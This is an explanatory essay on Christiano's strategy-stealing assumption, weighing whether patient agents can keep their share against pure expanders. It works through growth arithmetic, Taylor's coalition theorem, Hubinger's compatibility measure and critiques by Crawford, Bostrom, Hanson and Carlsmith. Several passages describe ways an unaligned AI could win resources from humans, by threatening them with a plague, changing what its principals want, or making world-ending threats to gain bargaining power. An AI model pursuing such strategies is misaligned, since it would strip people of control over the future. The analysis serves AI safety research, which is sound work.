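# Can patient agents with any goal keep their share against agents who value only growth? The strategy-stealing assumption and its critics

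## Two kinds of agent and what it means to keep a share

The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim about very long-run competition between agents who want different things. Paul Christiano proposed it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), while thinking about humans who share a world with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. He supposed that if one side has a strategy for gaining influence over the far future, a group of about the same size on the other side has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. If he is right, an agent's goals make little difference to how much of the future it ends up controlling. Critics think goals make a great deal of difference, and they worry most about a rival that wants only to grow.

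Two agents are enough to illustrate the disagreement, where an agent is anything that pursues goals, such as a person, firm, state or machine. Each starts with half of all owned resources, and many more are unclaimed. One wants to build something valuable in the far future, perhaps a million years from now, and does not mind waiting. The other wants only to grow. They are equally clever, and their goals never change. How much does each hold at the end?

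For most of the million years, the best thing the builder can do for its project is to grow, which is also what its rival is doing. The project will take resources, but the builder has not started it yet. If both grow at the same rate, both end with half. The builder loses share along the way only if something about wanting the project slows its growth.

### What the agents want

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. A miser and a woman saving to endow a hospital might save in the same way for thirty years, although money is a final goal for him and an instrumental goal for her. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. For example, an agent that wants anything from the future is more likely to get it if the agent survives to work for it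 and doesn't stop wanting it.

The builder is a patient agent. Its final goal concerns the long run, and it will postpone its reward to get more later. Christiano described such an agent in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), years before he named the strategy-stealing assumption. He imagined an altruist who wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the altruist began by making people happy, the rival would spread unchecked, so the altruist should gather resources too, keep a reasonable share, and use it later. Christiano concluded that natural selection favours patience, not selfishness as such. Similarly, patient investors eventually hold most of the money, whatever they mean to do with it.

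Christiano also noticed that organisations that value expansion for its own sake seem to expand easily, while others have trouble deciding to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values. He hoped this was a quirk of history that would pass once people could build organisations or machines that reason properly from ends to means.

The extreme case of such an organisation is a pure expander, an agent whose final goal is growth itself. The literature also calls these agents locusts or power maximizers. A pure expander could be highly intelligent under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so an agent could excel at all of these and want only to count grains of sand, or to grow. He allows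 some exceptions (a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long). The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a pure expander or evolution is to produce one.

The most obvious thing that might slow the patient agent down is consumption, which means using resources for what an agent ultimately values, so that they no longer help it grow. A patient agent has to consume eventually, or there was no point in waiting, while a pure expander never has to, because it values growth itself.

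An impatient agent values a benefit less merely because it comes later, and so tends to consume sooner. A discount rate measures how much less. At 2 per cent a year, a benefit a century away counts for about 14 per cent of the same benefit today. Someone who spends now because he may be dead next year is responding to a risk, which he could do without being impatient.

A scruple is a refusal to use certain means, such as lying or starting a war, even when they would win resources. Consumption reduces an agent's resources a little every year, whereas a scruple may make no difference for centuries and then lose the agent a great deal in the one contest where the forbidden means would have won.

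### Shares and amounts

"Keeping up" can refer to an agent's amount, which is the resources it holds, or to its share, which is that amount as a fraction of the resources held by everyone. An agent's amount can rise every year while its share falls towards zero, if its resources keep growing even slightly more slowly than the total.

The arithmetic comes from biology. Suppose a group holds n units and grows at a rate g, so that it adds g × n units a year. Its share, q, is n divided by the total. The total grows at the average of everyone's growth rates, weighted by their shares. Call that average ḡ. The group's own growth pushes its share up at the rate g, everyone's growth together pushes it down at the rate ḡ, and the net change is

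dq/dt = q × (g − ḡ)

Biologists call this the replicator equation. Argasinski and Broom (2012), in *Ecological theatre and the evolutionary game*, derive it in the same way, from each population's growth alone. In their field, a population's growth rate usually depends on which others are present. The simpler case of constant rates is enough to describe the two agents. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (2025) traces that case to the statistician R. A. Fisher.

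Say that both agents earn 5 per cent a year, and that the patient agent is not perfectly patient and consumes resources worth 1 per cent of its holdings annually. It grows at 4 per cent and the expander at 5. With half the resources each, the average is 4.5 per cent, so the patient agent's share changes by 0.5 × (0.04 − 0.045), which is a loss of a quarter of a percentage point in the first year. Nobody would notice. Here is what happens if each starts with 100 units and nothing else changes:

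| Years | Patient agent holds | Pure expander holds | Patient agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 104 | 105 | 49.8% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 13,150 | 27.7% |
| 300 | 12.9 million | 227 million | 5.4% |
| 500 | 32.9 billion | 3.9 trillion | 0.8% |

After five centuries the patient agent is more than 300 million times richer than when it began, and it has almost no share left.

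The shares depend almost entirely on the gap between the two growth rates and how long it lasts. Adding ten percentage points to both rates barely changes the path of the shares. If the patient agent lags for one century and then stops consuming, it keeps its 28 per cent from then on, but if it lags for ever, its share approaches zero. An argument that patient agents suffer some loss therefore shows that they lose everything only if the loss recurs.

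Whether this matters to the patient agent depends on its final goal. If it wants one magnificent library, 32.9 billion units may be enough, and the expander's trillions don't matter to it. If it wants as much of the universe as possible to contain happy people, every region the expander fills is a loss. A third kind of agent cares what the future as a whole is like. The economist Robin Hanson (2021) appeals to this concern in *On Evolved Values*, where he tells people who put other aims ahead of reproduction that they may do so, but that tendencies like theirs will then become "a declining fraction of future behavior".

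The growth in the table cannot continue forever, because the resources within anyone's reach are finite. Argasinski and Broom report a similar earlier result that when a habitat is full, selection between types stops unless adults keep dying and freeing places for newcomers. Likewise, once everything has an owner, the two agents' shares stop changing unless owners can lose what they hold. If they can, the contest continues, and an agent whose share falls now also has less than before.

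### Where the name comes from

In mathematics, strategy-stealing is a way of proving which player can win a game without finding the winning strategy. The standard example is Hex. Two players, Red and Blue, take turns colouring cells on a symmetric board of hexagons. Red tries to join the top edge to the bottom, and Blue tries to join the left edge to the right. A full board always contains exactly one such path, so there are no draws. *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) credits John Nash with observing that the first player has a winning strategy.

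Red moves first. Since the game is finite, involves no luck and cannot end in a draw, one of the players must have a strategy that always wins. If it were Blue, Red could colour any cell, ignore it, and play as if he were the second player. He would answer each of Blue's moves using Blue's own winning strategy, mirrored to suit Red's edges. If the strategy called for the cell he had already coloured, he would colour another and ignore that one instead. The extra cell would do him no harm, because an extra red cell cannot break a red path. Red would therefore win against a strategy that is supposed to beat everything, which is a contradiction. So Blue has no such strategy, and Red must have one.

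The proof requires the game to be symmetric, so that Red can do from his side anything Blue can do from his. In Go the second player usually receives compensation points, which are enough to invalidate the argument. The proof also requires that an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. In some chess positions, though, a player loses because he has to move and cannot pass.

Noughts and crosses meets both conditions, so the second player cannot force a win. The first player cannot force one either, because two careful players will always draw.

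Even where the proof works, it doesn't show Red where to play. Bodwin and Grossman studied a broad class of symmetric games in which players race to claim a winning set of squares, cells or other items. They showed that finding a winning first move, when strategy-stealing guarantees that one exists, is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. The result holds even when the two players have identical winning sets and no draw is possible.

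Christiano borrowed the name from Hex but not the proof by contradiction. In the long-run future, many players act at once and end up dividing resources, with no single winner. The symmetry in Hex can be checked by looking at the board, but whether agents with different values are in symmetric positions is the point in dispute. A patient agent would also have to work out what its rival is doing and then manage to do something similar, whereas the strategy Red "steals" in Hex turns out not to exist.

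The word "assumption" has also caused confusion. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety and decision theory, objected in the comments on the essay that Christiano seemed to be recommending that people try to make the claim true rather than assuming it. Christiano replied that he had meant a premise adopted for the sake of argument, and agreed that the research goal could use a better name. Dai added that "stealing" made some readers think of actual theft. Nash's theorem does not support the assumption, and the theorem would still hold if the assumption failed.

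### Races and handicaps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can go badly for a patient agent. One is a negative-sum race, such as an arms race, which leaves all parties worse off than an agreement they could have made. The other is a contest in which one side's own values put it at a disadvantage.

Suppose two patient agents are heading for 100 unclaimed units. If they travel at the same speed, they get 50 each. Either can burn 20 of its own units to go faster. An agent that does so alone gets 90 of the 100 and finishes with 70 after subtracting the fuel, while its rival gets 10. If both race, the extra speed cancels out and each finishes with 30. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does (70 beats 50, and 30 beats 10), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Their shares are still equal, but they have burned 40 units that either could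 have used. Both would gladly sign an agreement to stop if each could trust the other to keep it.

Suppose a pure expander replaces one of them. It cares only about how much ground it covers and how soon, so burning fuel is no loss to it. If both agents race, the expander covers the same 50 units as if both held back, but sooner, so it has no reason to sign an agreement to hold back. The patient agent can hold back and let its rival take 90 units, or it can burn fuel at the same rate and keep half the ground, with 30 units left for its project instead of the 50 it might have had. Copying the rival's strategy preserves the patient agent's share but destroys some of what it wanted the share for, while the expander loses nothing it cares about.

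Scruples can be a handicap of the same kind. If one agent will lie to win territory and the other will not, the liar has an advantage. It would lose something by agreeing to be honest, so the two agents don't both want such an agreement.

But such a handicap exists only relative to a particular rival. Two agents who both refuse to lie are even with each other, however much their final goals differ, and so are two agents who both consume 1 per cent a year. It would be an extraordinarily strong claim that no possible set of values could ever gain share against one's own, and a critic who can choose any rival will choose the pure expander. How much that choice proves depends partly on whether real competition would ever produce such a rival.

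## The view that any long-term goal can keep its share

Christiano's 2013 essay argues against the view, held by many people, that competition will gradually eliminate empathy over generations until only selfish agents remain. The patient altruist he describes can gather resources and also join with others to stop a rival from spreading.

Christiano argues that animals are preoccupied with food, mates and offspring because they don't plan the steps to a distant goal, not because selection favours selfishness as such. They follow drives with short-term rewards, and the drives that survived were the ones that happened to make their owners multiply. An agent that can plan over centuries doesn't need such drives.

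Humans plan better than squirrels, but they can't make copies of themselves that share their goals, and a charity that wants to last has to hire people with goals of their own. Christiano thought that machines might remove both limits. Selection would then act mainly on how much agents care about the future. (Carl Shulman has argued along similar lines about colonising space.)

The argument gives reason to expect that patient agents will shape the future, but not that they will be kind, because agents with cruel goals gain as much from waiting as agents with kind ones. To conclude that the future would be good, Christiano also had to guess what patient people want. He guessed that, judged by his own values, a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps ten times worse than those values, and probably not a thousand times worse.

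All this gives patient agents a motive to grow as fast as their rivals. It doesn't follow that they can.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* (2017) proves a theorem about how much a large group can be sure of getting. In her model, each of n players chooses an action without knowing X, a fact about the world. The actions and X together determine each player's share of a prize. The game is unit-sum, which means that no share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, so the players can't change the size of the prize. It is also symmetric, so if players swap actions, they swap shares too.

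Every player belongs to exactly one coalition. A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over what its members do together, so the members can let a coin toss decide for all of them. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition that has at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows the other coalitions' policies can get at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever X is.

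Suppose there are 1,000 prospectors, of whom humans control 990 and an AI controls ten, so that k is 100. X is whether the gold lies north or south. The AI's policy is to send all ten of its prospectors north with probability 0.7 and all ten south with probability 0.3. The humans divide theirs into 99 groups of ten, and each group tosses its own coin, with the same bias, to decide which way to go.

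There are now 100 groups of ten, all using the same policy in a game that treats every player alike, so each group expects the same share. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so the AI expects at most a hundredth of the gold and the humans expect the rest. The humans don't need to know where the gold is, or whether the AI's bias towards the north is wise, because a bad policy hurts all 100 groups equally. The theorem concerns averages, so the AI may still get lucky on a particular day.

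The humans also don't need to keep a secret among all 990 of them. Taylor thought this mattered because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The members of each group of ten have to coordinate, but so do the members of the AI's group of ten.

A minority has no such guarantee. Taylor shows this with a game in which each player names one of k passwords, and those who named the most popular one split the prize. A majority can pick a password at random and have all its members name it. Outsiders then guess it one time in k. With a thousand passwords, a coalition with 51 per cent of the players expects at least 99.9 per cent of the prize. Copying this strategy doesn't help the minority, because the majority's password will still be the most popular.

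The theorem therefore guarantees a patient agent a share against a pure expander only if the agent has at least half the players. If each has half, k is 2 and the patient agent is guaranteed half the prize on average. A patient agent with only a third of the players gets no guarantee from the theorem.

Even a majority can get less than its proportional share when its players don't divide evenly. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour split the prize. Two players form a coalition, with one choosing red and the other blue. If the remaining three all choose blue, the lone red player takes the whole prize. If they split two and one, each side has one winner and gets half. So the three can get at most half the prize, although they are 60 per cent of the players, because they can copy the pair's strategy but have one player left over. A commenter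 on Taylor's post pointed out that the theorem can't be improved here, because in some games a coalition with nearly two-thirds of the players can't get more than half.

The real world differs from the model in several ways. A policy in the model can't depend on X, so the theorem doesn't cover a rival who has found out where the gold is. Real agents also can't always match a rival's success by copying its actions, because the best action depends on an agent's circumstances. If a landowner gets rich by drilling for oil, a neighbour who drills in her own field may find none. Taylor suggests treating an action as a rule for choosing a plan based on one's circumstances, such as "survey your land and extract whatever is most valuable", but admits that it isn't obvious how to infer such a rule from a rival's behaviour.

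### From the theorem to the world

The strategy-stealing assumption is that something like Taylor's result holds outside the model. Christiano's 2019 essay stated it for humans facing an unaligned AI (one that doesn't want what people want), and specified that the humans should gain flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use. The same idea applies to any two sets of values. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, imagines a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only paperclips. The two behave identically until the end, when the machine makes paperclips and the utilitarian makes happiness.

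The influence has to be flexible because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. If a rival AI builds paperclip factories, humans need to copy how it got the money to build them, not the factories themselves. Money is the easiest kind of influence to copy because, as Christiano notes, an AI working for humans can do exactly what the other AI does and pay the proceeds into a different account.

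A strategy that yields only inflexible influence is less dangerous than it looks. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of people who carelessly hand a tenth of all power to a paperclip-making AI. If the AI uses its tenth to make paperclips, people lose a tenth of the future, which is bad, but they lose no more than that. An agent that values only growth would never stop expanding to make anything, so whether others keep their share depends on whether they can match its way of gathering more.

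Christiano gives two reasons to think the world resembles a unit-sum game. First, he argues that the total resources available depend mostly on distant stars, which nobody can influence yet. Colonising space sooner would bring in somewhat more, but present decisions shift the date by decades, while the stars change over billions of years. Second, he expects groups with different aims to eventually bargain to outcomes that can't be improved for everyone at once. If he is right, present decisions mostly affect how much weight each group's preferences get, unless those decisions cause extinction. Wei Dai objected in the comments on Christiano's essay that coordination might stay hard, especially across cosmic distances.

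Matching a rival is harder when its methods are secret. *A Rough Perspective* describes a hedge fund that has a million dollars and gives $100,000 of it to a competitor by mistake. The owner splits the remaining $900,000 into nine funds that each copy the competitor, so all ten earn about the same. But hedge funds guard their methods, and even if the nine funds knew the competitor's method, they might lack the engineers needed to use it.

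Christiano answered this worry in the discussion of his essay. He meant that an AI working for humans would use whatever procedure the other AI had used to find its strategy, rather than watch that AI and imitate its moves. Dai suggested that "strategy matching" would be a better name, and doubted that it would work for people who do their own planning. Someone playing chess against a superhuman machine may see that its pieces are better placed and still not know how to respond. She could hand every move to a machine of her own, which would aim directly at winning. Christiano thought that an AI that understood the argument would already be gathering what its user needs, because she would want it to. The exchange suggests that a patient agent can match a cleverer rival only if it's willing to delegate its planning.

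As in the theorem, the size of a group matters. People often prefer to work with those who share their values. If a group with 1 per cent of the world's resources gains by doing so, any group of similar size within the other 99 per cent can do the same. But the small group can't copy a strategy that needs 60 per cent of the votes. Christiano also describes a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favour one set of values. People with other values can't use the same manoeuvre there. They might set up a different parliament, but he isn't sure that even this would restore the balance.

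### Eleven exceptions

Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

| | Exception | Why copying fails | How much it worries Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI alignment | People may learn to build clever AIs that want paperclips before they can build ones that want what people want | More than anything else here |
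| 2 | Value drift over generations | Children replace their parents and want different things | Little, though it is the most obvious failure in history |
| 3 | Other alignment problems | Some goals, such as measurable ones, may make for more effective institutions | Somewhat, but less than AI |
| 4 | Human fragility | An AI can threaten people with a plague that wouldn't hurt it | Unclear, since machines have weak points too |
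| 5 | Persuasion as fragility | A rival can defeat an AI that serves "whatever Paul wants" by changing what Paul wants | Perhaps more than plagues, because avoiding other people costs so much |
| 6 | Asymmetric persuasion | A simple ideology may win converts more easily than a subtle one | More than either kind of fragility |
| 7 | Value-sensitive bargaining | A group with 1 per cent can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority has no matching threat | He is unsure, but it could be a big deal |
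| 8 | Recklessness | An agent that doesn't mind the world ending can take profitable risks | Not much |
| 9 | Short-term unity and coordination | Agents with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to combine | Not much |
| 10 | Simulations | If many civilisations like ours are simulations, influence may work in strange ways | Little, since he sees no obvious failure |
| 11 | Other preferences | People care about things besides the long run, and about how they get resources | Mostly a one-time loss, though he isn't confident |

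Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on the essay, looked for common causes of the exceptions. Some goals are easy to check, which makes it easier to build machines, institutions or alliances that serve them. Threats and recklessness matter because the prize can shrink, contrary to Taylor's model. A small group can also leave the work of preventing extinction to larger groups and put the resources it saves into growth. Other exceptions arise because people want things besides influence, such as staying alive and being able to talk to one another without losing their sanity.

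Much of the list doesn't apply to the builder and the expander, the two agents from the start of this account. They're equally clever and their goals never change, so neither has trouble getting machines or descendants to work for it. Recklessness helps the expander less than one might expect, because it can't grow in a destroyed world. The exceptions that still separate them most clearly concern what the builder wants along the way and what it refuses to do.

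Christiano gives an example in which humans start with 99 per cent of resources but devote only a tenth of them to the long run, while an AI devotes everything. The AI's 1 unit then competes with 9.9 human units, so it ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence instead of 1 (Christiano rounds this to 10). He expects this loss to happen only once, and thinks a majority might even recover it by taxing savers. He worries more about scruples. If they are strong enough, he thinks the strategy-stealing assumption probably fails, unless the majority agrees to crush anyone unscrupulous.

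He concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is ["a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true"]. He also doubts that a large majority would have to rely on copying at all, since it could simply stop the minority. On a page that now accompanies the essay, 23 people have estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation in this sense, and the median is 28 per cent. They chose to take part, so the median is weak evidence of what anyone else thinks, but it shows that the assumption is far from settled even among people who use it.

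Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for a newsletter, had a different reservation. He agreed that humans would probably keep at least 99 per cent of resources if they started with 99 per cent, had AIs that did what they wanted, and didn't fight among themselves. But he couldn't see how they would get into that position. In the futures he worried about, people fail to solve alignment and deploy AIs anyway, so most of the resources go to AIs that don't share human goals.

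### A premise, an aim and a property of machines

Dai noticed that people use Christiano's assumption in a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, humans can gain about as much flexible influence as a rival of similar size. In the stronger form, that influence is also enough for things to turn out well. Someone could accept the weaker form and reject the stronger one. For example, some decisions might have to be made before anyone has worked out what they want, and influence saved for later would then come too late to affect them.

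Dai objected to the word "assumption" because making the premise true is a research aim. Such an aim can be sensible while the premise is still false. Dai thought this aim made sense only if flexible influence would get people most of what they really want and the premise weren't too hard to make true. Otherwise, it might be better to persuade governments to coordinate, or to get far enough ahead to prevent rival AIs from appearing.

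Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing*, treats this compatibility as a property of a single AI system or of a procedure for training one. Roughly, a system is compatible with strategy-stealing if it's equally good at pursuing every goal people might give it.

Hubinger uses a common scale to compare goals as different as making money and making peace. All the actions a system could take are ranked by how well they serve a goal, with more weight given to simple ones. The scale depends on the fraction, q, for which choosing at random from the best q of that weighted list does as well as the system. The system's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ q bits. If q is 1/32, the power is 5 bits, because 1/32 is one half multiplied by itself five times. If q is one in a million, the power is about 20 bits. Hubinger's condition is that this number should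 vary little, as measured by its standard deviation, across the goals people might want the system to pursue.

Hubinger illustrates a failure with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Suppose Pichai has an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever he asks, but has 20 bits of power when he asks it to make money and only 5 when he asks it to leave the world in a good state (the figures are invented, not Hubinger's). Pichai might give it increasing influence because it makes so much money, or because Google has to compete with companies that use similar systems. His other goals would slowly lose out, even though the AI never disobeyed him.

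So a machine can lack Hubinger's property even if no hostile agent exists. And even if all machines had it, patient agents could still lose share. The builder that spends 1 per cent of its wealth a year would fall behind an expander with an identical machine, because the two agents would give their machines different instructions.

### Fanatics who grow faster

Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, criticises Christiano's 2013 argument using the replicator equation. He first divides the population into "shorttermists" and "aligned longtermists", who care about the far future and roughly share Christiano's values. He counts followers instead of resources and initially gives everyone equal influence.

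The aligned group starts at 1 per cent of the population and grows 10 per cent faster than the rest. If the unit of time is a year, Crawford's equation has the group passing 5 per cent after about 17 years (he writes 7, which seems to be a slip), half after 46 and 95 per cent after about 75. If the group grows 50 per cent faster, it makes up 60 per cent of the population within ten years. Crawford proves that when there are only two groups, the one that always grows faster will approach 100 per cent, provided the difference in their growth rates doesn't shrink towards zero. So far, these results match Christiano's prediction.

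Crawford then adds a group of fanatics. He has in mind people such as religious fundamentalists, Nazis and Maoists, who also care about the distant future but want something that Christiano would hate. They start at only 0.2 per cent. Their growth rate is 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the aligned group and 1 for the shorttermists. His equation gives the following shares:

| Time | Aligned longtermists | Fanatics | Shorttermists |
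|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 4.4% | 88.9% |
| 8 | 19.9% | 44.0% | 36.1% |
| 12 | 11.7% | 85.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.1% |

The aligned group's share peaks just above 20 per cent, shortly after time 8, and then declines, even though the group keeps growing at a rate of 1.5. By then the fanatics make up half the population and have raised the average growth rate to 1.5, so a group growing at that rate can no longer gain share.

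The victory of Crawford's fanatics fits Christiano's prediction that selection favours patience, because the fanatics are patient agents. But it undermines his hope that patient people will mostly want things he could live with.

The model is circular as an objection to the claim that any long-term goal can keep its share. The fanatics win because Crawford gave them a growth rate of 1.8 and their rivals 1.5. If both groups grew at 1.5, the aligned group would approach five-sixths of the population and the fanatics one-sixth, which is the five-to-one ratio they started with. Strategy-stealing is supposed to keep such gaps in growth from lasting. *A Rough Perspective* introduces it with the example of an investment firm that triples its money every year while another only doubles it. The slower firm's share would fall towards nothing if it couldn't copy the faster one.

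Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to grow faster than aligned longtermists for ever, but he thinks it equally unlikely that aligned longtermists would always outgrow every fanatical group. The outcome depends on growth rates over the long run, and he gives an example that favours Christiano. Aligned longtermists start at 5 per cent of the population and always grow at a rate of 1.5. Ten fanatical groups start at 9.5 per cent each and take turns to surge at a rate of 2, while the other nine grow at 0.8. One fanatical group is always growing faster than the aligned group, but each fanatical group averages only 0.92. After one full round of surges, the aligned group holds more than nine-tenths of the population.

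A serious objection therefore needs a reason why a gap would last. Crawford suggests that fanatics spread quickly in frightening times because they offer a simple message and a strong sense of belonging. He also suggests that they are quicker to use new technology in radical ways and to seize power ruthlessly. But he allows that careful thinkers may be better at achieving their goals, and that people who compromise find more allies. He doesn't claim to know which effects are larger.

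Crawford also doubts that longtermists will have more influence than shorttermists, even without fanatics. People who care about the future have the most to fear from an irreversible mistake, so they may hesitate, while someone with only short-term aims changes the future without much thought. His example is Donald Trump's decision to take the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. This hesitation is a good reason to expect patient people to miss some opportunities to set the course of history, but a weaker reason to expect their wealth to grow more slowly, since a cautious person can still save money and buy land.

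The more troublesome difference is that Crawford's groups compete for followers. A hedge fund can copy a rival's trades and spend the profits however it likes, but a movement that wins followers by preaching a creed is harder to copy because the creed is part of the method. Aligned longtermists could copy the fanatics' schools, newsletters and recruiting drives. If they also copied the message, they might grow just as fast, but their recruits would be fanatics.

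## The view that agents who value growth for its own sake pull ahead

Critics of strategy-stealing fear that competition in general resembles the contest for followers, so that anyone who wants something besides growth must give it up or fall behind. Bostrom (2004) worked out an early version of this fear in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Evolution has produced consciousness, love and science, but he thought nobody had good reason to be confident that it would keep producing things people value. He didn't predict that it would stop.

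Past progress is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of the planets where life appears, it dies out before anyone can think about the matter. The thinkers on the remaining planets would all look back on a long record of success, as people on Earth do, and they would see the same record if success were almost guaranteed.

Joe Carlsmith adds in an interview for ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition* that a process can produce someone and still be bad for them if it continues. He imagines small fish giving rise to bigger fish, which eat them. A medium-sized fish can be glad that the process produced medium-sized fish and still want it to stop there.

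### Minds without hobbies

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, people learn to copy their minds into computers. A copied mind, or upload, can duplicate itself almost instantly and hire specialist companies to do parts of its thinking, such as doing arithmetic, putting its thoughts into words and running its personal life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out.

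Eventually there may be no complete minds left, only specialised components trading with one another. Such a society could be richer and cleverer than any before it, yet have nobody to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom compares its components to companies and states. These are complicated and powerful, but most people don't believe they feel anything beyond what their members feel.

Uploads might instead remain conscious but lose everything they enjoy. The most profitable life could consist of endless, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep both their consciousness and their interest in things like friendship, games and art. He fears that agents who do nothing but work would outcompete them.

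Bostrom argues that this hasn't happened yet because human desires are out of date. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, but few men want descendants in the abstract. They want sex and they love their children, which used to have much the same effect. Human bodies also reproduce slowly, whereas a single upload that doubled every three days would have more than a billion copies after three months. No economy could grow that fast, so the average income would fall until each copy earned barely enough to keep running, and a copy that spent some of its time on other things, such as writing poetry, might not earn enough.

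Poetry could still survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail doesn't help it escape from tigers, but it attracts mates because only a healthy peacock can grow one. Wit and music may advertise human qualities in a similar way. Bostrom doubts that this would save them, because uploads don't need mates and could hire auditors to inspect one another directly, as lenders now look at bank statements instead of wristwatches. Some displays also have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs on the north-west coast of America, for example, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

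The losers of such a competition may die out, or they may survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, but with a falling share of the world's wealth. Bostrom regards even the second outcome as a disaster, because the winners would use up space and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. But he accepts that joyless machines might do good on balance if they made the total much larger, since a smaller share of it could then amount to more, just as a tenth of a million units is more than half of a thousand.

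### Saving now and living later

The cardigan-knitters lose because they spend time on their hobbies while the competition is still going on. A patient agent would work as hard as everyone else now and knit later. Nine years before Christiano published his essay on patient altruists, Bostrom asked whether people might invest in joyless enterprises first and then spend the returns on joyful lives. He saw several ways this could fail.

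Joyless agents might become powerful enough to seize other people's property, or to have governments write laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected them to be less productive and so to lose more than they gained. This argument applies well to hobbyists but poorly to patient agents, who have been investing as hard as their rivals and should be just as well armed. Bostrom also thought that alliances in a war would probably include both kinds of agent, and that some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in return for permanent protection.

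Even with perfect protection for existing property, unclaimed resources in space would go to whoever spread fastest. Hanson modelled this race in 1998. The savers' goals might also change before they spent anything.

Bostrom's remaining worry is about free riders. Suppose a million people all want there to be happy minds in the distant future. Each knows that her own savings will hardly affect the outcome, so she spends them on something else and hopes the others will contribute. If they all reason this way, there will be no happy minds. A pure expander that wants its own growth isn't tempted to free ride, because nobody else can do its growing for it. This is a real disadvantage of wanting something for the world at large, but it doesn't affect a single patient agent that is large enough to make a difference by itself, or a group that can make its members contribute.

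Bostrom also noted that societies might cut back on joyful activities before any rival overran them, in anticipation of the threat. He counts this as part of the loss, while Christiano sees it as what a sensible patient agent would do. Which of them is right depends on whether it ever becomes safe to stop cutting back.

### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson makes a more specific prediction about what the winners will want. He argues in *On Evolved Values* that selection favours brains that behave as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted as many descendants as possible, but only in the environments where they evolved. Human brains do this through a mix of habits and desires that people barely understand and that can misfire in a new environment. For example, few men donate to sperm banks, even though donating could give them more descendants.

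Hanson expects that, with enough further evolution, people's descendants will directly value having descendants and know that they do, because a creature that knew it wanted descendants could work out how to get them anywhere. He thinks this applies to artificial as well as biological descendants, and calls it one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

Changing the social order wouldn't change the prediction much. If angry mobs punish anyone who deviates from their norms, selection will favour people who please the mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who can influence that government. In both cases, the winners seek approval or influence as a means of having descendants. Hanson allows that in some stable arrangement, having the most descendants may also happen to serve another value, but he doubts anyone could maintain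 it for long.

He also warns against mistaking the spread of one's projects for evolutionary success. Someone might make the colour purple more popular worldwide. But if wearing purple doesn't help the traits that led her to promote it survive, and those traits are dying out, purple will eventually decline too. The same is true of projects that benefit others. If a woman gives up some of her own influence on the future to build a bridge for everyone, she makes it less likely that future people will build such bridges.

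Hanson's argument is persuasive about creatures that rely on drives, but much less so about patient agents, because they also know that they need to grow. On an unfamiliar planet, a patient agent and a pure expander would both look for the course of action that leads to the most growth, even though the expander wants growth for its own sake and the patient agent wants it for a project. Pursuing growth explicitly may well work better than relying on old habits, but an agent can do that without having growth as its final goal.

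A commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that people disagree about strategy-stealing partly because they mean different things by "values". Some mean the strategies by which a creature or a culture survives and spreads. In that sense, a traditional culture that gives up its customs to compete has given up its values. Others mean a goal that has nothing to do with survival, such as making paperclips. An agent with that kind of goal can change everything about how it lives and still want what it wanted before.

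### A galaxy for one per cent

Carlsmith asks whether good values can lose even when the people who hold them are excellent strategists. In the ForeCast interview, he and his host discuss a group of utopians who garden and look after the world, and an industrial swarm that wants growth at any cost. The utopians will lose if they garden while the swarm builds factories, but that may only show that they are bad at planning. Better planners would build factories first and garden once they had secured some territory.

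Carlsmith gives an example of how clever gardeners could still lose. Suppose an agent that reaches a galaxy can burn all of it, very wastefully, to travel 1 per cent faster to the next one. A paperclip maker wouldn't want to, because it came for the materials, but a pure expander would burn the galaxy and move on. If the gardeners refuse to do the same, the expander will reach every contested galaxy before them. If they match it through a hundred galaxies, they will have burnt ninety-nine and have only one left to plant.

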